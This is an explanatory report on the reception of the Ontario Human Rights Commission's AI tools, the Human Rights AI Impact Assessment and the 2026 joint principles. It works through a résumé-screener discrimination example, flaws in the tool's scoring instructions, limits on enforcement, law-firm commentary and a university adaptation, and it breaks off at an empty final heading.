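# Reception and influence of the Ontario Human Rights Commission's AI governance tools in Canada

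## What the two tools ask organizations to do

The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) is the public body that promotes and protects rights under the Human Rights Code, Ontario's anti-discrimination law. It educates, develops policy, holds inquiries and litigates. A separate body, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, decides complaints. Since late 2024, the OHRC has published two voluntary tools on artificial intelligence, each with a co-author. The Human Rights AI Impact Assessment (HRIA), published in November 2024, is a questionnaire for finding and reducing discrimination by AI systems. The joint principles, published in January 2026, are six standards for public bodies that use AI.

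The OHRC wrote the HRIA with the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent law reform agency at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. The Canadian Human Rights Commission (CHRC) also contributed. Parliament set up the CHRC in 1977, and it receives discrimination complaints against federal departments, banks, airlines and telecommunications companies. The OHRC wrote the joint principles with the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the province's privacy and access regulator.

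Both documents rely on two concepts from Canadian human rights law, protected grounds and adverse effect discrimination. Protected grounds are characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. Those in the Code include race, sex, age, disability, creed, family status and sexual orientation. The Code applies to public and private bodies in employment, housing, services, contracts and union membership. Adverse effect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) gives the example of a schedule that puts every employee on shift on Friday evenings, which most affects those with religious observances at that time. The harm does not have to be intended, and it is not a defence that a system's developers did not know of the effect or that privacy law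 kept an organization from finding out.

### From a joint statement to two tools

The OHRC and the IPC first wrote about AI together on 25 May 2023, when they urged the provincial government to adopt binding, detailed rules for AI in the public sector in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023). They praised the draft framework that Ontario had proposed in 2021 but thought it insufficient, and they noted that neither the federal AI bill then before Parliament nor the European Union's proposed AI Act would cover Ontario's public bodies. They wanted the rules to address safety, privacy, accountability, transparency and human rights. The headings of the 2026 principles include all five subjects in almost the same words.

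The HRIA has a separate origin in the LCO's work on AI, which began in 2019. The LCO concluded in a 2022 report that Ontario should have its own human rights impact assessment. In *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder*, which explains how the LCO designed the tool, Lindsay and Thomas (2025) report that many Canadian organizations were building AI governance programs that left out human rights or drew on foreign law and international ethics codes.

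The tool covers only discrimination. During early consultations, human rights experts objected that it would miss other harms. The objection has some force, because police biometric surveillance, for instance, threatens privacy and free speech even where it treats every group alike. Lindsay and Thomas accept the concern as legitimate but give mostly practical reasons for the narrow scope. Other assessments already deal with privacy and data security, and a tool that covered everything would be too general or too long to use. Some rights, such as freedom of expression, also bind governments but not companies, and the LCO and OHRC wanted one tool for both.

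### The questionnaire, step by step

The LCO and OHRC recommend a team with technical, legal, human rights, business and community expertise, and they want it to complete the assessment at four times:

- when the organization explores and develops the idea for the system;
- before it makes the system available to outsiders, as when a vendor offers a model to purchasers;
- within ninety days of a material change in the system;
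- every year, as part of regular maintenance and review.

Part A has 26 questions. Questions 1 to 4 cover what the system does, its objectives in order of importance, whom it should benefit, whom it could harm, and what the alternatives are. An organization needs these answers later if it wants to justify unequal results, because it has to show that the system meets its objective and that nothing less harmful would work.

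Questions 5 to 9 concern use and context. Question 5 is whether the system makes a decision, or provides information or a score that may influence one. Referrals and rankings count, even as one small step among many, but text editors and navigation tools do not. Question 6 is whether the decision falls in an area that human rights law covers, such as hiring, housing, education, health care or policing. Question 7 covers biometric tools, question 8 the tracking of behaviour such as keystrokes or purchases, and question 9 the ability to influence or predict behaviour on a large scale. For question 9, the LCO and OHRC have social media, chatbots and search engines in mind.

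In questions 10 to 13, the organization considers the population affected. It assesses whether the area has raised concerns about bias in the past (10), who is exposed to the system and what their demographics are (11 and 12), and whether the system could affect a historically disadvantaged group (13).

The sorting rule in the HRIA works on these answers.

- "Yes" to question 5 and to at least one of questions 6 to 9: the system may be at high risk. The organization should finish this section and complete sections 3 and 4, which hold questions 14 to 26.
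- "Yes" to question 10 or question 13: the system is at high risk because of whom it affects, and the organization should likewise complete sections 3 and 4.
- "No" to question 5 and "yes" to at least one of questions 6 to 9: the system is not at high risk for now. The LCO and OHRC encourage the organization to carry on anyway and to watch for changes.
- "No" to all of questions 6 to 9: the system is not at high risk because of its use, whatever the answer to question 5, but the organization still has to answer questions 10 to 13.

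An organization may stop only if it has answered questions 5 to 13 and neither the system's use nor the population it affects makes it high risk. It should still revisit the assessment every year and within ninety days of a material change. Almost any system that deals with the general public could affect a historically disadvantaged group, so most organizations with such systems will have to continue because of question 13 alone.

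Questions 14 to 22 are for a system that exists but is not yet in use. The organization records whom the system flags or selects (14), whether the results differ by protected ground (15), whether the system relies on factors that correlate with a protected ground (16), and whether it assigns people characteristics that are not in the data (17). A "yes" to 15, 16 or 17 means differential treatment. Question 16 is awkward to answer because it uses one yes-or-no box for both whether the organization has tested the system and whether the test found a correlated factor.

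Questions 18 and 19 are for organizations that cannot tell whether differential treatment is occurring, often because they hold no data on race or religion. The LCO and OHRC say these organizations are in a "precarious position" and advise them to consider acting as though it is occurring. Questions 20 to 22 concern whether the law permits the treatment: whether the system's purpose is to advance a disadvantaged group, whether anyone suffers an adverse impact, and whether there is a justifiable reason. To show a justifiable reason, the organization needs evidence that using another system, or none, would cause it undue hardship, not just some hardship, in health, safety or cost.

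Questions 23 to 26 cover accommodation. An organization that triages clients through an app may need to offer another option to people who cannot use it because of a disability or their religion. It should also test the system with diverse populations and check for harm to children.

The system then falls into one of six categories.

| Category | Description | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not high risk | Reassess annually and after a meaningful change |
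| II | High risk, low stakes ("no" to question 5) | Monitor how people use the system; reassess |
| III | High risk, no differential treatment | Keep testing; apply Part B |
| IV | High risk, unable to assess | Act as if there were differential treatment; improve the assessment |
| V | High risk, differential treatment within an exception | Audit regularly; involve lawyers and human rights experts; apply Part B |
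| VI | High risk, differential treatment without a clear justification | Consider limiting or abandoning the system; apply all of Part B |

The label on category II does not fit the sorting rule. Under that rule, a system with a "no" to question 5 and a "yes" to question 7, for example, is not currently at high risk. No category amounts to a pass. The categories were a compromise. Many companies had asked for a certificate that they could publicize or rely on in a human rights dispute, as Lindsay and Thomas recount, but human rights experts and academics replied that nobody could approve an AI system in advance, because the law depends too much on the facts and AI systems are too unpredictable.

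Part B has 33 further questions, on mitigation. Six concern internal procedure, including who oversees the assessment, who has authority to fix a problem and whether staff can raise one without reprisal. Fourteen deal with disclosure, data quality and explainability (whether people can understand how the system reached a result). Six concern consultation with the communities affected. The final seven deal with testing, through independent audits, measures of fairness, techniques for removing bias and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave).

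### A constructed example: the résumé screener

In a hypothetical example, 400 women and 400 men apply to an employer that uses software to score résumés. The software shortlists 60 of the women (15%) and 100 of the men (25%).

The employer answers "yes" to question 5 because the score influences who gets an interview, and "yes" to question 6 because hiring is a covered area. These two answers are enough to send the employer on to section 3. The answers to questions 10 and 13 are also "yes", because job applications have a history of bias concerns and women are a historically disadvantaged group.

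For question 15, the employer compares results by sex. Women are half of the applicants but 37.5% of the shortlist, because the software chose 15% of the women and 25% of the men. If it chose both at the same underlying rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 160 out of 800, or 20%, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or about 0.028. The actual difference of 0.10 is about 3.5 times the standard error (z ≈ 3.5). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in ten thousand, so the employer answers "yes".

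The employer uses Question 16 to look for the cause. The LCO and OHRC name gaps in work experience as a known proxy for sex, because women are more likely to take time off for childcare. For example, the software might never see an applicant's sex, but shortlist 5% of the people with a gap in their work history and 30% of those without one.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap | 240 | 80 |
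| Shortlisted from these (5%) | 12 | 4 |
| Applicants without a gap | 160 | 320 |
| Shortlisted from these (30%) | 48 | 96 |
| Total shortlisted | 60 of 400 | 100 of 400 |

A woman and a man with the same kind of history have the same chance here. The difference arises entirely because more women have gaps, and removing a field for sex would not change it. As with the Friday shift, the same rule applies to everyone but produces a worse result for one group.

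The HRIA sets no acceptable difference in selection rates, because Canadian law accepts no percentage of discrimination. The pattern has to be significant and not the product of chance, but no universal measure fixes how large it must be. A fixed cut-off would also ignore sample size. If 3 of 20 women and 5 of 20 men were shortlisted, the rates would be the same 15% and 25%, but z would be only about 0.8 and chance could easily explain the difference. Once chance is ruled out, the remaining questions are about purpose, harm and necessity, which the size of the difference cannot answer. For the same reason, the LCO and OHRC treat fairness metrics as an addition to legal analysis, not a replacement for it. One metric on their list, demographic parity, compares selection rates across groups, and the screener fails it. Another, equal opportunity, compares the rates among qualified applicants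 only, so the employer must first decide who was qualified and whether a gap in work history is relevant to that.

The remaining questions concern justification. The screener is not a program to advance women, so the answer to question 20 is "no". An applicant left off the shortlist loses a chance at the job, so the answer to question 21 is "yes". If the employer could ignore work gaps at little cost, it has no justifiable reason, and the answer to question 22 is "no". Everything in the explanatory text points to category VI and to limiting or abandoning the software.

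### Two faults in the scoring instructions

However, according to the results box under question 22 of the HRIA, a "no" means that the differential treatment is likely not discrimination. Taken literally, this would clear an employer that has no justifiable reason for the treatment. The adjoining text contradicts this, since it permits an apparently discriminatory system only in very rare circumstances and only for a justifiable reason. The categories in section 5 also contradict it, since a "yes" to question 22 leads to the exception in category V and a "no" to all of questions 20 to 22 leads to category VI. The sentence in the box is almost certainly a drafting error. Its wording matches the box under question 21, where it makes sense because a system with no adverse impact is probably not discriminatory.

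The French version, the Law Commission of Ontario's *Évaluation de l’impact de l’intelligence artificielle sur les droits de la personne* (2025), repeats the error, although it corrects a cross-reference in category IV that in English leads back to category IV itself. In June 2026 the LCO's web page for the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* still listed only the November 2024 edition. In *Ontario Human Rights Commission publishes Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Tool* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper presented the erroneous sentence as the commissions' view without noting the reversal, though it recommended legal advice on the question.

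A less obvious fault affects the résumé screener more. Category V covers any system with a "yes" to question 20, 21 or 22. But a "yes" to question 21 means that the system harms someone, which is not an exception. An employer that followed the instructions exactly would put the screener in category V because it disadvantages women. Category VI requires a "no" to question 21, so it would cover only systems without an adverse impact. The sensible reading is that an exception needs a "yes" to 20, a "no" to 21 or a "yes" to 22. A careful lawyer would see this at once, but an organization without one might miss it, and the LCO hoped to reach people without training in human rights law, among others.

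### The joint principles

The IPC and OHRC published the *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 21 January 2026. The document describes how an AI system, and the institution behind it, should behave from design to decommissioning. It has no questions to answer and no categories. The two bodies treat its six principles as interconnected and equally important.

- *Valid and reliable.* The system must meet independent testing standards and do its job consistently, including for Ontario's diverse communities. Institutions should test it before deployment and regularly afterwards.
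- *Safe.* Any new use calls for a new assessment. Institutions should turn off a system that becomes unsafe, for a time or for good, and review the harm it did.
- *Privacy protective.* Institutions need clear legal authority for the personal information they use, and should use no more than the purpose requires. People should have at least a right to a review of lower-risk automated decisions. For high-risk ones that can materially affect their well-being, they should be able to opt for a human decision-maker.
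- *Human rights affirming.* Institutions should look for systemic discrimination and correct it, for example by adjusting training data. They should avoid using one system uniformly on diverse groups, because of the adverse effects that can follow. Governments must not use AI to target people unduly for taking part in social movements.
- *Transparent.* Institutions should publish a plain-language account of the system, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and be able to explain how and why it produced a result.
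- *Accountable.* Institutions should carry out privacy, human rights and algorithmic impact assessments at the outset, and name one or more people with responsibility for the system and for pausing or retiring it. Affected groups should be able to challenge decisions. Staff should be able to report non-compliance to an independent oversight body without fear of reprisal, and that body should have the power to order corrections.

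The opt-out from high-risk decisions is probably the most demanding of these measures, but its reach is uncertain because the IPC and OHRC do not define "high-risk". A note there refers readers to the HRIA and to the IPC's guide to privacy impact assessments. If institutions used the HRIA's sorting rule, people could choose a human for a great many decisions, including the shortlisting of job applicants.

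The principles cover more subjects than the HRIA but apply to fewer organizations. They include privacy, safety, accuracy and freedom of association, which the HRIA does not cover. The HRIA is for any organization, public or private, and for any algorithm or automated decision system. The IPC and OHRC address the principles to the Ontario public sector and the broader public sector, and take their definition of AI from the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, Ontario's 2024 statute on public sector AI.

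Some early accounts were unclear about whether the principles apply to private companies. Global News, in *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence*, included the private sector in the audience. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's announcement, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles* (2026), first refers to "organizations" in general and then describes what public bodies must do. The law firm Borden Ladner Gervais read the document more precisely, saying that it applies directly only to public bodies, though companies can draw on it. Companies that sell AI to public institutions have a further reason to read it, since the IPC and OHRC expect vendors to design and describe their systems so that the institution can understand how they produce their results. A private employer with the résumé screener would therefore have only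 the HRIA to work through, while a ministry that bought the same software would have both documents to consider and questions to ask the vendor.

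## Whether voluntary tools can protect people from discrimination

The law does not require organizations to use either tool, but it prohibits them from discriminating whether or not they complete the HRIA. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission warn users that claiming to have complied with the HRIA does not protect an organization from liability, and that the tool is not legal advice. The duty not to discriminate comes mainly from the Government of Ontario's *Human Rights Code* (1990), which prevails over any other Ontario law that does not expressly override it.

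The Code mostly provides remedies after someone has suffered harm. The HRIA could add to that protection if it led organizations to find discrimination earlier.

### Enforcing the Code against an AI system

A person who believes that someone has infringed their rights can apply to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario within one year of the incident, or of the last incident in a series. The Tribunal can accept a late application if the delay was in good faith and causes nobody substantial prejudice. Another person or an organization can apply on the person's behalf, with their consent. If the Tribunal finds an infringement, it can order compensation, including for injury to dignity, feelings and self-respect. It can also order the organization to change its future practices, even if the applicant did not ask for that. A court can also award compensation, but only in a lawsuit that has another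 legal basis as well.

This process is hard to use against software. In the résumé screener example, a woman the employer rejected would know that she did not get an interview, but not that the software had shortlisted men at a higher rate, or why. At a party's request, the Tribunal can appoint someone to gather such evidence by entering business premises, obtaining documents and using the organization's computer systems to produce readable records. But the applicant must first suspect discrimination and file an application.

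The OHRC can open an inquiry without a complaint if it believes one is in the public interest. The people it appoints can enter premises, access records and question people. If an organization refuses, the OHRC can authorize an application to a justice of the peace for a search warrant. The Tribunal can later receive what the inquiry finds as evidence. An inquiry is probably the best tool in the Code for dealing with a system that treats thousands of people slightly worse, with no single obvious victim.

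However, the OHRC can recommend changes after an inquiry but cannot order them. Some organizations follow its recommendations. The OHRC reports in *OHRC releases its 2025–26 annual report* (2026) that many school boards have adopted or updated literacy practices in response to its Right to Read inquiry. If recommendations fail, the OHRC can apply to the Tribunal in its own name. The Tribunal can then order an organization to change its practices but cannot award compensation, which is available only on an application by or for the person harmed. The OHRC can also intervene in such an application, though it needs the applicant's consent to become a party. Obstructing an inquiry and disobeying a Tribunal order are offences punishable by a fine of up to $25,000, but prosecution requires the Attorney General's written consent.

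There is little sign that the OHRC has used these powers on AI. In the same June 2026 release, it described its AI work over the year as the joint principles and its contribution to the federal AI strategy. It mentioned no inquiry or Tribunal application about an AI system. A press release is not a full record, but the OHRC would probably have mentioned its first such case.

Charlotte-Anne Malischewski, chief commissioner of the federal human rights commission, said that Canada cannot wait to discover harms after the fact, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canadian Human Rights Commission urges government to engage diverse communities*. Malischewski called for strong oversight and safeguards in advance, as well as redress for people harmed by AI systems.

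### Whether the Tribunal has to consider the tools

Some OHRC documents have legal weight without being binding. Section 30 of the Code allows the OHRC to approve policies it has prepared and published as guidance on the Code. Under section 45.5, the Tribunal may consider an approved policy in any case, and must consider it if a party or intervenor asks. Under section 45.6, if the OHRC took part in a case and believes the final decision conflicts with an approved policy, it can ask the Tribunal to refer the question of law to the Divisional Court.

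Neither tool appears to have the status of a section 30 policy. At the end of May 2026, neither was on the list in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Policies and guidelines*. The newest entry dated from May 2025, six months after the HRIA came out, so the OHRC had updated the list since then without adding the HRIA. The omission is slightly weaker evidence for the joint principles, because the list had no entries from 2026. Section 30 also refers to policies that the OHRC itself has prepared and published, whereas both tools have a co-author. The LCO's catalogue lists the HRIA as a guide.

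A party could still cite the HRIA before the Tribunal, perhaps to show that an employer had a tool available to test its software. But the Tribunal would have no duty to consider it, and the OHRC could not rely on it to seek a referral to the Divisional Court.

Approval would matter because courts and the Tribunal have given OHRC policies "great deference", according to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Appendix A*, which explains the purpose of its policies. The phrase comes from *Quesnel v. London Educational Health Centre*, a 1995 Ontario decision that made deference depend on the policy being consistent with the values of the Code and developed through public consultation. The LCO consulted widely on the HRIA, so the tool might meet the consultation condition if the OHRC wanted to approve it. The OHRC would first need to correct the box under question 22. Otherwise, a respondent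 could cite an approved policy to argue that unjustified differential treatment is probably not discrimination.

### What the regulators can do with the joint principles

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission strongly encourage institutions to adopt their joint principles, which they say "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI. A ministry that departed from a principle would not be breaking the law for that reason alone. But if it faced an inquiry, it would have trouble arguing that it could not have known what the regulators expected, for instance that it should have someone responsible for shutting down an unsafe system.

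In response to a bad assessment, the OHRC could open an inquiry or go to the Tribunal, but it could not order the institution to do anything. The IPC can make binding orders about records and personal information under Ontario's privacy and access laws. It could therefore act against a ministry that had no authority to collect applicants' data, but probably not against one that collected the data lawfully and then shortlisted fewer women.

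Some of the principles have no obvious enforcer. A system might be unreliable, for example, without infringing anyone's privacy or discriminating against anyone. The IPC and OHRC write that institutions should answer to an independent oversight body with the authority to enforce all the principles, which suggests that neither of them has that authority now.

### The argument over a mandatory assessment

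While the LCO was designing the HRIA, there was disagreement over whether its use should be compulsory, which Lindsay and Thomas describe in their March 2025 backgrounder. The LCO's catalogue page lists the OHRC as a co-author of the backgrounder, but according to its disclaimer, the LCO wrote it and it does not necessarily represent the OHRC's views.

Many of the people whom the LCO consulted thought that the HRIA had to be mandatory to be effective. They doubted that organizations would complete it thoroughly without a legal obligation. They also feared "ethics washing", in which an organization uses an ethics exercise to look responsible without changing its conduct. For example, an employer could advertise that it had put its résumé screener through a human rights assessment without mentioning that the screener had been placed in category VI.

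Others preferred to let organizations, especially companies, adopt and adapt the HRIA as they saw fit. They worried that detailed rules would deter innovation or not suit every context, and pointed out that guidelines are easier to change as technology changes. Some did not see how prescriptive requirements would fit into companies' existing compliance procedures. The LCO also heard that the HRIA would probably be too onerous for small organizations and could give an advantage to large ones with compliance departments.

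The LCO does not think a completely voluntary HRIA is enough. It wants federal and provincial legislation to require public and private organizations to carry out a human rights impact assessment, and would accept a requirement in regulations as second best. But it would be wary of writing the questions from the HRIA or any other tool into law. Standards, directives and sector guides would supply the details, and an organization could use the HRIA or an equivalent that suited its work.

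A flexible legal duty deals fairly well with the objection about rigid rules, because a bank and a hospital could meet it in different ways. It does less about ethics washing, though Lindsay and Thomas expect a legal duty to greatly reduce that risk. The duty would at least stop organizations from skipping the assessment, but they could still do it badly, and a flexible duty leaves more room for that than a strict one. Flexibility also does little for a small business that has nobody to adapt the assessment. The LCO's example of successful adaptation is a banking tool that the Australian Human Rights Commission developed with a major bank.

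The OHRC has not gone as far in its joint statements. In 2023, it and the IPC asked for binding rules, but only for the public sector. When the HRIA came out, the OHRC and LCO "call[ed] on" the Ontario government, employers and everyone else with duties under the Code to use it, according to Settlement At Work's *OHRC and LCO release new tool to help organizations assess AI technologies*, a repost of their announcement. That is a request, but OHRC requests have contributed to legislation before. The OHRC considers its policy work on mandatory retirement at least partly responsible for a 2006 change to the Code that made the practice illegal for most employers.

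### Weak points in self-assessment

Civil society groups were criticizing AI impact assessments before the HRIA existed. Lindsay and Thomas quote a 2021 paper in which the US research organization Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that a poor assessment could be "little more than a box-ticking exercise". They also quote the digital rights group Access Now, which warned in 2022 that assessments could become "smokescreens" for abuses. All three organizations also saw a use for good assessments. Their criticisms are of impact assessments in general, not the Ontario tool, but several apply to the HRIA.

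Data & Society and its co-author observed that every aspect of an assessment is tied to who carries it out. An organization using the HRIA chooses the team, answers the questions and decides what to do about the answers. Question 28 of Part B is whether an independent third party audited the system for discrimination, but an organization can answer "no" and proceed.

The LCO accepts self-evaluation for low-risk systems but thinks that high-risk ones need an external evaluation, or at least an external review of the completed HRIA. Some people asked the LCO whether outside review was necessary, since organizations remain legally responsible for their systems. But that responsibility protects people only if those harmed can find out and complain, which is the weak point of the Code. The LCO also wants some government oversight, because it worries that the growing number of private compliance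 firms may lack independence or be lax. The HRIA doesn't provide for external evaluation, external review or government oversight, and a voluntary questionnaire could hardly provide for them.

An organization can keep a completed human rights impact assessment private. Question 9 of Part B covers what the organization has made public, including a summary or the full answers, but it can answer that it has published nothing. The Law Commission of Ontario wants the law to require public bodies to post at least a summary in a public registry, because governments have failed to disclose AI systems even after promising to. For companies, it suggests that disclosure might depend on the level of risk.

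Existing disclosure law covers only part of the problem. Ontario's Working for Workers Four Act requires employers that use AI to screen applicants for publicly advertised jobs to say so in the posting. The woman in the résumé example would learn from the posting that software had screened her, which might prompt her to ask questions, but she would not learn the selection rates.

More disclosure could give organizations more reason to avoid looking for risks. Private sector representatives asked the LCO whether organizations would complete the HRIA at all if they then had to reveal the risks they found, even those they had dealt with. Even without a disclosure rule, the OHRC could obtain a completed assessment in an inquiry and use it before the Tribunal.

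In a hypothetical example, an employer estimates that losing a discrimination case would cost it $100,000 and puts the chance of that at 3%, so its expected loss is $3,000. A serious assessment, with lawyers, data scientists and people from the communities affected, could easily cost more, so the employer might save money by skipping it.

The LCO and OHRC reply that ignorance is no defence. That is legally correct, but it affects what happens once a case reaches the Tribunal and does little to raise the 3%. A better reply is that the record can also help the organization. An employer that wants to justify unequal results has to show undue hardship, and the HRIA produces the kind of evidence it would need. But an employer with no justification doesn't get this benefit, and its software most needs testing. A legal duty to assess, with a penalty for ignoring it, would give such an employer a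 reason to comply that advice doesn't provide.

An assessment describes a system at one moment, and a system that learns from new data may behave differently a few months later. The HRIA therefore schedules yearly and ninety-day reassessments, with more frequent monitoring for large language models and other systems that regularly take in new data. Colorado's AI statute, as signed in May 2024, made the same two intervals mandatory for high-risk systems. An organization that followed the timetable could still run a changed system for almost three months before reassessing it. The joint principles are stricter on one point, since the IPC and OHRC expect a comprehensive assessment for any new use of a system.

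An organization can leave the HRIA after question 13 if it finds no high risk. The Canadian Human Rights Commission raised a general objection to sorting systems by risk in a March 2024 submission to the United Nations human rights office, which Lindsay and Thomas quote. It argued that systems that look harmless don't get proper oversight, and that several of them together can produce discrimination that no one intended. For example, if five systems in a row each let women through at 95% of the rate for men, women get through all five at about 77% of the men's rate (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Each system's gap might be too small to distinguish from chance.

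The submission came out eight months before the HRIA and was not about it. The LCO agrees that no AI system should escape human rights analysis entirely, and replies that the HRIA puts every system through its first questions before exempting any from the rest. Question 13 also keeps in the process most systems that interact with the public. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that someone may misjudge a single system as harmless, provided the organization answers question 13 honestly. It does not address cumulative effects, because the HRIA assesses one system at a time.

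### Assessments that are already mandatory

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020. A department that wants to use an automated system in making administrative decisions must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results in English and French on the government's open data portal. This is close to the LCO's model of a binding duty with a separate tool.

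Lindsay and Thomas wrote in early 2025 that the federal questionnaire had only two questions on bias, both under the heading of data quality. The directive also did not cover biometric, behavioural or fraud detection tools unless departments used them for administrative decisions. The Treasury Board, which is responsible for the directive, was then reviewing it for the fourth time and considering whether to address discrimination more fully and ban certain systems.

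Article 27 of the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, legally requires organizations that deploy certain high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups and the arrangements for human oversight. The Act includes no questionnaire for the assessment, so it too separates the duty from the method. The assessment covers more rights than the HRIA does, but organizations whose systems fall outside the high-risk categories do not have to do one, so the objection about low-risk systems applies here too.

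The federal directive does not apply to Ontario ministries or private employers. The HRIA is a much more thorough examination of discrimination than the one federal departments had to complete in early 2025, but these ministries and employers do not have to do it.

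## How lawyers and organizations have used the tools

The law does not require anyone to use either tool, so their effect depends on whether organizations choose to. Canadian Lawyer reported the HRIA's launch the next day in *LCO teams up with Ontario Human Rights Commission on AI impact assessment* (So, 2024), and Law Times covered the LCO's backgrounder in *Ontario Law Commission releases background on artificial intelligence human rights impact assessment*. Several law firms also wrote about the tools for their clients.

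### What law firms told their clients

Law firms sell compliance advice and often recommend it at the end of their bulletins. These bulletins show how lawyers understood a tool, but they do not show that any client used it.

Deeth Williams Wall only summarized the tools. In the firm's newsletter, Di Felice (2024) described the HRIA on 27 November, three weeks after its launch, and Bettio (2026) described the joint principles on 11 February.

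DLA Piper went through the HRIA almost question by question on 11 March 2025 but did not recommend completing it. The firm advised organizations to consider confidentiality and legal privilege, and to see a lawyer, before answering any question about the risk of breaking human rights law. Privilege allows a client to keep certain communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. For example, an employer that tested its résumé screener without a lawyer could create a record showing that women did worse, and might later have to hand that record over. If lawyers directed the testing, the employer might be able to withhold some of the record.

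This is sensible advice for the employer, but it conflicts with the LCO's hope that organizations will be open about their assessments. It also makes the HRIA's use harder to measure, because an organization that followed the advice would probably not tell anyone it had completed one.

DLA Piper came closest to criticizing the HRIA in its comments on question 20, where answering "yes" means that the system is designed to advance a disadvantaged group and is probably not discriminatory. The firm pointed out that not every such system qualifies as a "special program" under the Code, so an employer could answer "yes" in good faith and still be discriminating.

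In 2026, most of the firms treated the joint principles as a sign of what regulators expect. Torys published *Ontario's IPC and OHRC issue principles for responsible AI use* (2026) on 23 January, two days after the principles came out. The firm advised organizations to consider whether their AI policies needed updating, and warned businesses serving the public sector that the expectations could be "passed on downstream". For example, a ministry could write the principles into its contract with the company that supplies its résumé screener.

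Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined*, published on 2 February 2026, was more emphatic. If an institution's AI comes under privacy or human rights scrutiny, the firm wrote, "these are the standards regulators will use to evaluate you". Of the five firms that discussed the principles in more than a newsletter summary, only Lerners also recommended the HRIA by name. It told institutions to document everything in accessible language, including their decisions about a system's design. DLA Piper had been much more cautious a year earlier, though Lerners was writing mainly for public bodies.

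DLA Piper addressed the subject again on 27 February in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI* (2026). It recommended that any organization developing or using AI in Ontario assess how well it follows the principles, since the regulators may use them to judge compliance. It added that following the principles does not replace complying with employment, privacy and human rights law. Torkin Manes' *New Framework for Canadian AI Governance*, an undated bulletin published after the launch, also recommends reviewing the principles alongside existing policies, and presents them as a way to reduce legal risk in the public and private sectors.

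On 17 March, Deschamps Marquis (2026) gave a short summary for Borden Ladner Gervais (BLG) in *Ontario's IPC And OHRC Develop New Guidance For Responsible AI Adoption*. She described the principles as part of an emerging "soft law", meaning standards that influence conduct without being enforceable.

None of these firms criticized the joint principles. Nor did any of them mention the undefined term "high-risk" in the opt-out from automated decisions.

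### The University of Waterloo's version for educators

The LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission encourage organizations to "adopt and adapt" the HRIA into their existing assessments. The most detailed adaptation so far is probably the University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025), by L. Long. Long thought the HRIA was needed and valuable but would be difficult to apply in education, and spent the weeks after its release developing another version. A librarian, a management sciences professor and an ethicist gave feedback. Long also used Microsoft Copilot to improve the wording and suggest further benefits, risks and mitigation strategies.

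The guide keeps the HRIA's division into assessment and mitigation, but it is less than half as long.

| | HRIA | Waterloo guide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in Part A | 26 | 17 |
| Questions in Part B | 33 | 10 |
| When a system may be high risk | Certain combinations of answers about its use, or a "yes" about the people affected | "Yes" to any one of five questions |
| Result | One of six categories | No categories |
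| Unequal results | Compare results by protected ground, then look for an exception or justification | Plan how to find and reduce bias |

Three of the five high-risk questions resemble ones in the HRIA. They concern high-stakes decisions such as grading and admissions, the analysis of students' faces or behaviour, and effects on protected or vulnerable groups. Long added the other two, on whether the AI presents itself as a teacher, expert or mentor and whether it impersonates a real person, because students may trust such a system too much and stop thinking critically.

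Other additions concern teaching. Educators write down the learning outcomes the tool should support, plan how to collect and respond to feedback, and draft a statement disclosing their use of AI. The guide also covers privacy and students' intellectual property, which the HRIA leaves to other assessments.

The biggest omission is the HRIA's series of questions about whether unequal treatment is permissible. Leaving it out avoids the errors in the HRIA's scoring instructions. But an educator who finds that a tool treats disabled students worse gets advice on mitigation and alternatives, without an equivalent of the category VI advice to consider abandoning the tool.

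An appendix partly fills this gap with three short analyses of possible discrimination. In one, exam-monitoring software flags students for suspicious behaviour because of their tics. In another, a learning platform uses past performance to steer students from underrepresented communities towards easier material. In the third, study plans designed for flexible schedules disadvantage students who care for relatives.

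The appendix has two legal mistakes. It attributes the three-part test for discrimination to *R. v. Jordan*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision about delays in criminal trials. The test comes from *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)*, a 2012 decision about a student with dyslexia. The appendix also treats socioeconomic status as a protected characteristic, but neither the Code nor the guide's glossary lists it as a ground.

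The filled-in example is about a fictional app for ordering pizza. The possible harms include inaccurate delivery times, biased recommendations, leaks of private information and failure to consider dietary restrictions. The restaurant would address them by reviewing its algorithms, keeping staff available for complex orders and surveying customers. Customer service specialists would review the feedback every month. The alternatives include ordering by phone.

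The example shows how to fill in the form but gives little help with discrimination. For instance, it does not mention that dietary restrictions can be religious. The example is part of a "quick start" selection of eight questions, which leaves out all five questions about high risk. The guide tells readers to go on to the full version, but someone who stopped at the quick start could assess a grading tool without learning that grading is a high-risk use.

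Waterloo offers the guide to educators "wishing to assess" an AI application, but the guide doesn't require an assessment. In nine of its ten hypothetical scenarios, an instructor, librarian or other staff member completes the assessment. Waterloo also invites feedback through a survey, but the guide includes no figures on the guide's use.

The University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Students* (2025) is a companion version that includes a worksheet. In one scenario in the educators' guide, students in an ethics course use it to assess an AI tool of their choice. The student version warns that sharing someone else's original ideas with an AI tool could count as academic misconduct.

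### Public bodies that require the HRIA

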